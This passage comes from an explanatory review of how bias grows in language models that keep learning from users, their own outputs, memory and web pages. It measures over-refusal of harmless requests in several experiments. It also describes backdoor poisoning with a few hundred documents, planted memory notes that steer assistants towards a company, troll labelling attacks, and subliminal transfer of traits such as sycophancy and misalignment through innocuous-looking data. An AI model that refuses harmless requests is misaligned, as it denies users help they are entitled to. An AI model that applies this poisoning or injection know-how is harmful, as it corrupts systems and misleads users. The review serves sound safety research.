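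*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that collapse generally persists in a mixture unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* finds that a model trained on a mixture is worse than one trained on the same amount of real data. The defenders of accumulation ask instead whether the error keeps growing without limit, and *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) reports that it does when new data replaces old but not when data accumulates. Both findings can be true, since a model can be somewhat worse than it would have been on real data without its error growing without limit. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation prevents collapse for sufficiently well-behaved models but that some others collapse anyway.

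Keeping the original data in the training set helps limit bias only if that data meets an acceptable standard for bias. It preserves rare dialects, but also the association between nurses and women.

### Measuring bias over generations of language models

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tracked a social bias through such a loop. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 27,752 human-written biographies split equally among 28 occupations. The model then kept the first 30 tokens of each biography and generated the rest, so about half the text in the new collection was its own. They trained the model on this collection, had it write another, and repeated this for five rounds.

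To measure bias, they gave the model new human-written biographies and asked it to choose between the correct occupation and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each of the 28 occupations, they took the difference between the model's success rates for men and women, then combined these differences into a single gap.

| Training after the first human-written round | Gap at start | Highest gap | Gap at end |
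|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written biographies only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Continuations of human openings | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continuations, restarting from the same earlier model each round | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| New biographies written from three examples | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |

Repeated training alone does not explain the increase, because the gap stayed roughly level on human text. Much of the increase came from a few occupations. At the start, the model recognised female nurses 9 percentage points more often than male nurses, and by the end 43 points more often. The 4-point gap for surgeons disappeared.

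By the fifth round, the model in the last row scored 24.6% on a four-choice test of general knowledge, about what guessing would achieve, and it had also become worse at identifying occupations. Its recovery is therefore not an encouraging sign, since the gap can shrink when a model does worse for everyone.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The model did get better at predicting its own training text throughout, so training loss was again no guide to the problem. But general knowledge was hardly stable in the continuation experiment, where the score fell from 42% to 32%, and it fell to 35% on human text as well. Among other measures of bias, one roughly doubled, while on a test of stereotyped sentences the model chose the stereotype slightly less often at the end than at the start. The result is good evidence that a loop can amplify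 a gender bias in a small model, but weak evidence about how much it would do so in a large one.

Political bias does not necessarily grow in the same way. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) trained chains of small models on political tweets for 20 generations. The share of politically neutral tweets increased, suggesting the models were moving away from strong statements. The final political lean varied with the lean of the original human tweets and the choice of model, with Falcon3-1B ending slightly further left than the others. Cleaning the tweets while ignoring the model's own slant would have addressed only one of these two causes.

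### When a starting bias grows, persists or fades

Hardt's theory includes a simple account of language models that train on a mixture of fresh human text and their own output. Let *P*<sub>t</sub> be the probability a model gives to some word after round *t*, *P*\* the word's frequency in the fresh text, and *λ* the share of training text that the previous model wrote. If each model fits its data perfectly and samples faithfully from what it has learned, then

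*P*<sub>t+1</sub> − *P*\* = *λ*(*P*<sub>t</sub> − *P*\*).

Each round multiplies the model's distance from the fresh text by *λ*. If there is no fresh text, *λ* is 1 and the model never changes. The model eventually matches the fresh text if the supply is constant, wherever it started.

Real systems may not sample words at the probabilities they learned. Many have a temperature setting, *T*, and a value below 1 makes probable words even more probable. With two possible words, it multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 1/*T*. Proskurina and colleagues used a temperature of 0.9, which may be one reason the gap grew in their experiment. If a model that uses "she" for 55% of nurses trains only on its own text at that temperature, the figure passes 60% after seven rounds, or after 22 rounds if it starts at 51%.

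The table applies both rules to the nurse example, where the standard is equal representation. It shows the probability of "she" after ten rounds.

| What each new model trains on | Starting at 50% | Starting at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Its predecessor's text, sampled faithfully | 50% | 55% |
| Its predecessor's text, at a temperature of 0.9 | 50% | 64% |
| 80% predecessor's text, 20% fresh text that says "she" half the time | 50% | 50.5% |
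| 80% predecessor's text, 20% fresh text that says "she" 90% of the time | 86% | 86% |

A small bias persists when a system faithfully reproduces its own tendencies, grows when the system exaggerates them, and fades when enough fair data arrives from outside. Cleaner initial data helps most when the system exaggerates, because there is less bias to amplify. It also has a lasting benefit when the system reproduces its tendencies faithfully, as it does for patrols in districts with equal crime.

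Most assistants that learn from the public are closer to the last row, because their fresh data is skewed. For these assistants, as in the one-weight model, curation only delays the bias. The model's own text slows the decline, since training on the fresh text alone would take it to 90% in a single round.

Keeping all earlier data slows this change much further. In Hardt's version of the loop with an accumulating pool, if a fifth of each round's new text is fresh, halving the remaining distance eventually takes 32 times as many rounds. This delay would help a developer whose original collection was well curated, but it would also slow the recovery of a system that was biased when released.

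Premise 4 is therefore true of only some loops. A loop is most dangerous when a system exaggerates what it has learned and receives little data that it did not influence. In the last row of the table, however, the bias comes from the fresh text, so it would appear even if the system never learned from its own outputs.

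## Screening new data as it arrives

Premise 3 assumes that nobody holds data that arrives after release to the same standard as the curated data. A company could apply that standard by filtering each day's conversations, ratings and web pages before its system learns from them.

### How a screen works

The developer first records which account sent each item, when it was sent, and whether a person or a model wrote it. If an account later turns out to belong to an attacker, the developer can find everything it contributed. A classifier then scores each item for abuse, spam or anything else the developer wants to keep out.

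Next, a cap limits how much any one account can add. If an attack needs 250 poisoned examples in an update and the cap is five per account, the attacker needs 50 accounts. The cap also prevents a sincere enthusiast from outweighing a hundred quieter users. Items with borderline scores wait for human review.

Finally, the developer trains a copy of the model on the new batch and compares it with the current version on a fixed bias test. The copy should train on the same mixture of data as the real update, because the poisoned number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment had no visible effect until clean lists were added.

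### A million messages a day

Suppose an assistant receives a million messages a day, and 1% of them are biased by the company's standard. The screen catches 95% of the biased messages and wrongly rejects 2% of the others.

| | Biased | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rejected | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| Kept | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |

About two thirds of the rejected messages were acceptable. The screen is far more likely to reject a biased message than an acceptable one, but acceptable messages are 99 times as common.

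Screening still helps a lot, cutting the biased share of the data from 1% to about 0.05%. That should be enough where the outcome depends on proportions, as it does in the one-weight model. But poisoning can depend on the number of bad items instead, and 500 a day is twice the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. Their documents were much longer than a chat message, though, and all taught the same behaviour.

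A stricter cut-off would stop more biased messages but also reject more acceptable ones. If it caught 99% of the biased messages and wrongly rejected 10% of the others, only 100 biased messages would get through, but the company would lose 99,000 acceptable ones. Each extra biased message stopped would mean losing another 198 acceptable ones. People could check the rejections, but at a minute each, the 29,300 from the original cut-off would keep 61 people busy for eight hours a day.

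### Whose messages the screen rejects

Losing 2% of the acceptable messages would do little harm if the mistakes fell evenly on everyone, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, explains why they probably would not. It cites a 2019 study in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. In the same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in every one.

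Newer tests suggest that the problem remains. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, which scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". These are ratios of scores, so the number of messages a company would wrongly reject also depends on its cut-off. The finding comes from one independent researcher, but it is consistent with the comparison of 16 filters by Deas and colleagues.

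Using a large language model as the screen may not solve this. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models all preferred to continue a text in standard English even when the text so far was in African American English. A developer who uses such a model to score messages for quality, or to tidy them up, could lose the dialect, though the experiment did not test toxicity screening.

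To see how these mistakes create a new bias, suppose a tenth of the acceptable messages are in the dialect, and the screen wrongly rejects 8% of them and 1.3% of the rest. That is roughly the ratio Dodge and colleagues found for C4's blocklist. The average is still 2%, so the overall figures look no worse.

Now suppose that 600 of every 1,000 reactions from the dialect's speakers are praise and 400 are complaints. Complaints contain more strong language, so the screen rejects 17% of them but only 2% of the praise. That leaves 588 pieces of praise and 332 complaints, so the approval rate appears to be 64% instead of 60%. If other users' true approval rate is 64%, the screen has removed the evidence that the assistant serves this group worse.

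### BlenderBot 3 and the trolls

In August 2022, six years after Tay, Meta tried to build the defence that Tay had lacked into its chatbot BlenderBot 3. The chatbot is old by the standards of the field, but Meta published its design, data and results. A classifier and a list of keywords checked both the user's message and the bot's draft reply, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022). Meta planned to retrain the bot on its conversations in large batches, which left time to filter them first.

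In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls. They built a test in which simulated users label about ten messages each as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from 200 of these labels. Helpers label everything correctly, while ordinary trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time. The trained classifier's error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were trolls.

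To find the trolls, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part and had it predict the labels in the remaining one. They treated a label as suspicious if it disagreed with the prediction. Removing suspicious labels one by one reduced the error rate to 19%. The best method also removed everything from users whose labels were suspicious too often, which reduced it to 12%. Someone who knew exactly which labels were wrong could have reached 8%.

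A softer method gives each message *x* a score of

*αf*(*x*) + (1 − *α*)*g*,

where *f*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over the same user's other messages, and *α* sets the balance between them. Take a doubtful label with *f* = 0.4, and let *α* be 0.5. It scores 0.65 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.3 if they average 0.2. The method therefore gives users with a good record the benefit of the doubt. Its error rate was 15%.

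Even the best method threw out a lot of good data, since only 54% of the examples it removed were troll examples. It also failed against users whom Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls. These users send only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to recognise, and label them all safe. Against them, the method raised the error rate from 21% to 28%, and no other method did better than ordinary training. A sincere user who politely expresses a prejudice and approves when the bot agrees would look much the same.

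All of these methods also depend on most of the labels being right. If most users share a prejudice, the model learns to predict it, and the methods treat the few users who object as suspicious. A defence against trolls could then reinforce a bias that most users sincerely hold.

Judging whole users can also magnify a classifier's bias. Suppose every user in the dialect example sends 20 acceptable messages, and the company discards all data from anyone with three or more rejections. If the mistakes are independent, the company discards the data of 21% of the dialect's speakers but only 0.2% of other users. Even if the classifier were only twice as likely to reject an acceptable message in the dialect (3.6% against 1.8%), the company would be about six times as likely to discard a dialect speaker's data.

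### What happened in public

Within days of its launch, BlenderBot 3 claimed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022). Fortune's *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported similar behaviour. On 8 August, Meta AI (2022) replied that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, or fewer than 300. But only a quarter of participants gave any feedback, and a user who believed a false claim about the election would have had no reason to flag it.

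This case differs from Tay's because Meta was still collecting these users' conversations and had not yet trained the bot on them. The offensive replies must have come from the original training, from web searches or from what users had just written, so filtering out trolls before the next update could not have prevented them.

Shuster and colleagues also measured bias directly. They inserted pairs of terms for people, such as two nationalities or two religions, into the same sentences and tested whether one term made the sentences more predictable to the model than the other. For the largest version of BlenderBot 3, 74% of pairs differed significantly, compared with 73% for the model Meta had built it from. Fine-tuning on chosen conversations, some of them about safety, therefore made almost no difference to this measure.

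The following year, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) reported on 353,000 conversations people had with Meta's bot. About 30% were adversarial or toxic. Training a smaller version of the bot on everything its users had written made its replies worse. A model trained on users' ratings to predict whether people would find a reply good was right 80.7% of the time. Removing ratings from suspicious users raised its accuracy to 82.0%, while training it on labels from paid workers instead raised it to 88.8%.

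The updated bot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%. So learning from the public can improve a chatbot if people check enough of the data, but these figures measure the quality of replies, not social bias.

Later systems also filter user feedback. *WildReward* (2026) describes about 186,000 user reactions taken from real chats and warns that users often react badly even when a model is right to refuse a request, so complaints about refusals can mislead training. But some of those complaints are justified, and discarding them all would hide unequal refusals like those Poole-Dayan and colleagues found in Claude Opus.

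*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains from training on users' conversations, but its experiments used a fixed collection and left live learning to future work. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) tested a system that learned from simulated users while it worked. The system's score rose from 21.3 to 28.95 even when 80% of the users' comments were deliberately misleading, though the numerical ratings that came with the comments stayed accurate. A version that did not anchor its learning to users' feedback scored 28.23, so the system could tolerate bad comments but gained little from them.

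### What no single message shows

A screen that checks messages one at a time misses any bias that lies in their proportions, such as the share of nurses called "she". A developer who thinks of counting the pronouns will find the skew easily, because chance alone rarely moves the share by more than three percentage points in a random sample of 1,000 sentences. But nobody can count every association in advance, and experiments on subliminal learning show that an association in data can be very hard to detect.

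In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text written by another model, even though the text has no visible connection to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it was more likely to choose cats. Screening the data for mentions of cats would have found nothing, because it contained only numbers.

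Cloud and colleagues' explanation requires both models to start from the same weights. In a simplified version, suppose training gives the teacher the trait by changing its weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on any text then change by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student with the same starting weights takes one training step of size *s* towards those outputs, which changes its weights by *sJ*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ. To find out whether this moves it in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

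Δ · (*sJ*<sup>T</sup>*J*Δ) = *s*|*J*Δ|².

This is never negative, so imitating the teacher's numbers cannot move the student away from the trait and will usually move it closer. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the argument does not apply to it.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, and that it weakened when they changed the system prompt. A Qwen model trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. But in *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its trait by steering its internal activity, and they passed the trait on even when they trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues' method worked in only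 one of the four models they tried.

A shared base model matters a great deal but may not be essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small Pythia models. When teacher and student had the same base model, the student ended up with a stronger preference than every control in 97% of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

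Tang and colleagues also found part of the hidden signal in how often each number appeared, which can't be seen in any single list. They recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random at the same rates. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect on animal preference in the Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in another family of models.

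These experiments mostly concern favourite animals, and nobody has shown that a social bias spreads this way in a commercial assistant. But a system that trains on its own conversations always meets the main condition, because its teacher is an earlier version of itself. If an operator's instructions make an assistant favour one brand, deleting every mention of the brand from its conversations might not remove the preference.

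Selecting which harmless items to keep can also teach a model a trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers, one marked as better, and kept those in which an instruction such as "be sycophantic" most increased a model's preference for the answer marked as better. The selected pairs looked unrelated to the trait, but training on them produced it, even in different models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs this way for sycophancy and for misalignment. A method that analysed each selection as a whole recovered instructions that described the hidden trait.

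Judging whole batches is therefore a promising addition to a screen. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model investigate a dataset of 1,000 examples and predict whether fine-tuning on it would make another model misaligned. Given one case in which misalignment increased and one in which it did not, their system rated the first as riskier about 80% of the time. Leading models that only read 100 examples and guessed did so between 48% and 65% of the time.

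The forecasts also helped identify individual examples to remove. On multiple-choice tests, models trained on the remaining data were usually less misaligned than models trained on all of it, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. The forecasts covered failures such as sycophancy and deception, but not unequal treatment of groups. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

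### Screening notes and web pages

The company has less time to check material from memory and retrieval. An assistant may use a saved note in the next conversation and a web page within seconds, so the company cannot hold either for days or test its effect on a copy of the model.

A note is easier to check than a page because the system writes it once and may read it many times. BlenderBot 3 saved either a short fact from each message, such as that the user has a black cat, or nothing, and users could see what it had stored in a panel. Microsoft found planted notes that told assistants to recommend a company. A toxicity classifier would have let them through, but a rule to save only facts about the user would exclude most of them. That rule would also block a user's own request to recommend one shop first, so the assistant could ask the user to confirm such notes.

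For web pages, a company can block known propaganda sites or tell the model to look for a second source. Neither helps much when only one side has written about a subject, as in the data voids that the Pravda sites filled. BlenderBot 3 often copied sentences from its search results, errors included. As with training data, pages that are each acceptable can be slanted as a group. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues discovered how often Russian-language answers cited state-linked sources only by comparing thousands of answers. A company could count such citations by language and subject, then change how its search ranks sources.

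### Who decides what counts as bias

Every figure for a screen's accuracy depends on someone's judgement of which messages are biased. Xu and colleagues showed paid workers the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate, and the workers rated 45.8% of them good. We cannot tell from these numbers whether many of the users were wrong or the workers missed what had offended them.

Annotators have biases too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist views flagged anti-Black language less often than other annotators did, and flagged African American English more often. A classifier trained on their labels would make both mistakes, and would look accurate when tested against those labels.

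A majority vote among several annotators removes individual quirks but not a view that most of them share. A company could instead ask members of the affected group, although they may disagree, as the native speakers who judged stereotypes for Deas and colleagues did. It could also publish its standard and the screen's rate of wrong rejections for each group. Measuring that rate for a dialect would require a more reliable way to recognise the dialect than the program those speakers checked.

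## Limiting how far learning can change behaviour

Some biased data will get past any screen. A developer can also limit how far learning can change the model, so that this data has less effect.

### A penalty for moving away

The simplest limit is a penalty for moving away from a version of the model that the developer has tested. In the one-weight model of how often nurses are called "she", training then minimises

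½*h*(*w* − *w*<sub>new</sub>)² + ½*k*(*w* − *w*<sub>0</sub>)²,

where *k* is the strength of the penalty, *w*<sub>0</sub> is the value at release and the other symbols mean the same as before. The slope is zero where *h*(*w* − *w*<sub>new</sub>) + *k*(*w* − *w*<sub>0</sub>) = 0, so the weight settles at

*w* = (*h* · *w*<sub>new</sub> + *k* · *w*<sub>0</sub>) / (*h* + *k*).

If *k* = *h*, the weight stops halfway, so a model that starts at 0.5 and learns from conversations in which 90% of nurses are women ends at 0.7 instead of 0.9. Curation alone only delayed the bias in this model, whereas a penalty reduces the final bias. To stay within a limit of 0.6, the developer needs *k* = 3*h*.

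The penalty also reduces useful changes by the same proportion. The last column of the table shows a model released with a bias that its new data would correct.

| Strength of penalty | Starts at 0.50, new data at 0.90 | Starts at 0.55, new data at 0.90 | Starts at 0.70, new data at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| *k* = *h* | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| *k* = 3*h* | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

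A penalty therefore makes curation more valuable. Models that start at 0.50 and 0.55 end at the same value without a penalty, whereas a penalty permanently preserves a fraction *k*/(*h* + *k*) of the difference between them. It also preserves part of any bias that the curators missed.

The penalty also has to measure distance from a fixed model. If the developer measures each update from the previous version instead, with *k* = *h* and the same kind of data each time, the weight rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, so the penalty only adds another delay.

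### Protecting important weights and replaying old data

In a model with billions of weights, an equal penalty on every weight would hinder all learning. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, adds a separate penalty for each weight:

(*λ*/2) Σ *F*<sub>i</sub>(*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *θ*<sub>i</sub><sup>0</sup>)².

Here *θ*<sub>i</sub><sup>0</sup> is the tested value of weight *i*, *F*<sub>i</sub> estimates how much the behaviour worth keeping depends on that weight, and *λ* sets the overall strength. The developer calculates *F*<sub>i</sub> from examples of the behaviour. If no examples involve fair treatment of nurses, the weights responsible for it are protected only by chance.

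Replay mixes earlier training data into the new data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) adds the loss on replayed data, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the loss on the new task. In the one-weight model, replaying old text that fits best at *w*<sub>0</sub> has the same effect as the penalty, and *k* depends on how much of the replayed text is about nurses. In the paper's toy experiment, a tiny model learned four operations on three-digit numbers, such as sorting and addition, one after another. Replaying examples the model had generated itself fully preserved the earlier skills. A developer who no longer has the original data can therefore still use replay, but text a model generates will also contain its biases.

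In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) kept the number of training examples fixed and found that replacing new examples with replayed ones preserved more old abilities but reduced gains on the new task. They also found that average accuracy can hide losses, which show up only when researchers track the questions a model used to get right.

Unlike a penalty, replay can pull a model towards better behaviour than it had at release. A balanced set of sentences about nurses pulls the weight towards 0.5 even if the model started at 0.55. The developer then uses curated data at every update instead of only once. But *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026), a paper on how much old data to replay, warns that replay can amplify biases in the stored data.

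### How well refusals survive

Most tests of these methods measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests, not whether it is socially biased. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful, with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 school mathematics problems and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

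| Method during mathematics training | Harmful requests answered | The same, when 20% of the new data was harmful | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 83.3% | 24.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | not tested | 23.8% |
| Matching the earlier model's internal activity | 2.7% | 55.6% | 20.4% |
| Replay, matching the earlier model's outputs | 0.5% | 3.5% | 22.0% |

Replay worked best and needed few stored examples. When a tenth of the new data was harmful, the model answered 2.3% of harmful requests with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with only 50. However, it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 1.3% without replay. Elastic weight consolidation was much less reliable. When the new task was programming, it cut harmful answers from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the model's programming score fell from 20.7% to 8.5%.

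In a later experiment, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) compared two uses of replay in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained models on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn, and replayed the same 500 examples during each task. In one version, the model learned to give the written answers stored with those examples. In another, it learned to match the original model's outputs. The table shows the averages over three task orders. The harmless requests came from a set designed to be easily mistaken for harmful ones.

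| | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama 3: harmful answered | Llama 3: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Matching the original's outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Learning the written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |

As the penalty formula predicts, matching the original model's outputs preserved Mistral's habit of answering harmful requests and Llama's habit of refusing harmless ones. Ordinary training had removed most of Llama's refusals of harmless requests but made it less safe, and matching prevented both changes. Learning the written answers removed Mistral's habit of answering harmful requests but made it refuse harmless ones. A more even mix of harmful and harmless examples, tested on two task orders, lowered Mistral's refusals of harmless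 requests by 11 to 15 percentage points but raised its harmful answers by 1 to 6 points. Scores on the three tasks barely differed between methods, so a company that checked only those scores would have missed these differences in behaviour.

### Choosing examples that push less hard

A developer can leave out the examples that would change the model most instead of adding a penalty. Bach and colleagues calculated the gradient of each training example to measure how strongly it would change the weights. Attempts to get harmful answers from Qwen2.5 succeeded 18.4% of the time after fine-tuning on the 20% of examples with the largest gradients, compared with 5.8% after fine-tuning on the 20% with gradients closest to the median.

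They then trained three models on four tasks in a row, choosing examples near the median within each batch. Averaged over the four stages, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5 was 36.7% with ordinary training, 33.5% with a penalty for changing the model's outputs, 17.4% with elastic weight consolidation and 10.2% with selection. For Llama 3.1, the corresponding figures were 44.2%, 43.6%, 40.2% and 18.3%, though they varied widely between stages. Selection needed about 50% more computation than ordinary training.

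This method could be a poor choice for preventing bias. Suppose a model says "she" for 90% of nurses. In the one-weight model, a sentence with "he" produces a gradient nine times as large as one with "she" (1/0.1 against 1/0.9). If most of the new sentences use "she", the median is a "she" sentence, and the selection drops the "he" sentences that might have corrected the model. In a real training example, the pronoun accounts for only part of the gradient, so the effect would be weaker. Bach and colleagues did not measure social bias.

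### SafeAnchor and the missing figures on bias

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) combine several of these ideas. They use 500 examples of safe behaviour to estimate which combinations of weight changes affect safety most, and find that about eight in each layer account for 90% of the variation. During later training, they remove most of the part of each update that lies along those combinations, and penalise changes to the model's outputs on the safety examples. After training on each new subject, they test the model on 200 harmful requests and briefly replay the safety examples if its refusal rate has dropped by more than 5%.

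Researchers tested SafeAnchor, a method for preserving a model's safety during further training, by training Llama 2 7B on medicine, law and programming in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 85.2 with SafeAnchor and to 43.6 without protection. It fell to 52.1 with elastic weight consolidation and to 64.8 when 10% safety data was mixed into each subject. The model trained with SafeAnchor did almost as well on the three subjects as the unprotected one, scoring 61.4 against 62.7.

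The score still fell by about two points per subject, and after two more subjects it was 81.6. SafeAnchor's output penalty compares each model with the previous one, not the original, which may be one reason small losses add up. If each weekly update lowered the score by two points, a system would lose as much in six months as the unprotected model lost in three steps, although a weekly update might change a model less than training on a new subject does.

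One third of the safety score measures social bias using BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes when it lacks the information to answer. The other two thirds measure refusals and truthfulness. Guo and colleagues report only the combined score, so readers cannot tell how bias changed. A fall of 6.2 points in the average could mean that all three parts got slightly worse, or that the bias score alone worsened by 18.6 points. The test that triggers the replay would not detect the second case, because it contains only harmful requests.

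Studies that do measure bias give little reason for confidence. *HateDebias* (2024) examined models that detect hate speech and found that correcting them for one kind of bias after another left them more biased than correcting for all kinds at once, which suggests that later corrections can disturb earlier ones. *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (2025) fine-tuned BERT to reduce gender stereotypes and found that regularisation, the family of methods that includes these penalties, neither reduced overall forgetting nor improved performance on another task. Neither study tested whether a penalty keeps an initially fair model fair through a series of skewed updates. Developers would need that experiment most, but nobody seems to have run it.

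### Freezing the weights

A developer can also make the penalty infinite, so that the weights never change, and let the system learn only through its memory. Tablan and colleagues tested this with 97 customer service tasks at a simulated bank. The model could search about 700 policy documents and attempted every task four times. After each attempt, it was told whether it had succeeded, and if it had failed, it was sometimes also given the correct sequence of actions. It then wrote a rule for future use, in the form "when this happens, do that".

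Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% with rules based on verdicts alone, and 17.0% with rules based on corrections. Corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%. By the fourth attempt, Claude was completing 48 of the 97 tasks, up from 26 on the first.

These conditions were favourable because the feedback was always correct and the model repeated the same tasks, although the simulated customers' wording varied. Each experiment also ran only once. Still, the results show that a company can get useful learning without changing the weights it has tested.

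If a rule turns out to be biased, the company can trace it to a conversation and delete the rule. Deleting the whole store returns the system exactly to the version that passed its tests. Tracing is harder when the memory system rewrites its own contents. The one in this experiment merges duplicate rules and derives new ones from groups of related rules. If several of the original rules shared a bias, deleting them might leave a rule derived from them in place.

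A model with frozen weights can still act on biased notes, whether an attacker planted them or a sincere user supplied them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* by connecting six models to three kinds of memory and simulating 100 exchanges with a user. The user asked ordinary exam questions, but a second model rewrote some of them to include a prejudiced aside, while keeping the questions themselves legitimate and solvable. One kind of aside blamed a setback on some group, another expressed patronising concern, and a third presented a stereotype as a statistic.

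After every 20 exchanges, the researchers tested the system on decisions such as estimating a job candidate's salary. The full test has 3,776 scenarios covering race, gender, age, disability and five other categories. Scenarios in the same set differ only in the person's group. The system could read its memory during these tests but not add to it. Its bias grew over the 100 exchanges and spread to categories unrelated to the prejudices it had stored, although no model's weights changed.

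A standing instruction to be fair helped only a little, and less as the memory filled. Attaching a fairness label to each exchange before storing it worked better, reducing the growth of bias by more than half and the spread between categories by more than 40%. The researchers supplied the prejudice themselves, so the experiment cannot show how fast bias would build up with real users. But a company that freezes its model's weights still has to check what its system stores in memory.

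### Removing a bias after the system has learned it

Unlearning trains a model further to remove something it has learned, such as a bias, because the weights contain no single entry to delete. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents BiasUnlearn, a method that uses pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they express a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. It lowers the probability of the stereotyped sentences and raises that of the opposite ones. It also penalises changes to the model's outputs on unrelated text.

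The first test measured how often each model preferred the stereotyped sentence, where 50% is ideal. Llama 3 8B fell from 67.7% to 51.7% and Mistral 7B from 65.2% to 49.9%. On a second test with different sentences, Llama's figure for religion fell from 74.3% to 52.4%. The ability to tell meaningful sentences from meaningless ones fell by 0.4 points in Llama and 1.4 in Mistral. BiasEdit, an earlier method that edits the weights directly, reduced that ability by 26 points in Llama and 14 in Mistral.

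If training continues too long, the model begins to prefer the opposite of the stereotype, so BiasUnlearn swaps the two sets of sentences whenever the preference for stereotypes in a category falls below 50%. GPT-2 Large lost 35 points of language ability when the researchers left out the training on opposite sentences, and its preference for stereotypes fell to 43%, overshooting the 50% target, when they left out the penalty on unrelated text. Related biases, such as those about race and religion, shift together, so correcting one can disturb the other. And because 50% is an average, a model could reach it by strongly favouring the stereotype in half the sentences and its opposite in the rest.

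The changes also worked when the researchers calculated them on a pre-trained model and added them to a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Llama's score fell from 66.0% to 50.8%. Liu and colleagues conclude that pre-training embeds these biases and that ordinary fine-tuning leaves them in place. These findings support careful curation of pre-training data and suggest that a developer could reuse one correction across several versions of a model. The researchers did not train the corrected models on new biased data, so it is unknown how long the correction would last.

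A continually learning system would need such repairs repeatedly, often when nobody knows which data caused the damage. *ErrorEraser* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for image classifiers. It uses "data bias" to mean wrong labels, not social bias. Its program flags training images that look unusual for their label, trains the classifier to put them in a dummy category, and then deletes that category.

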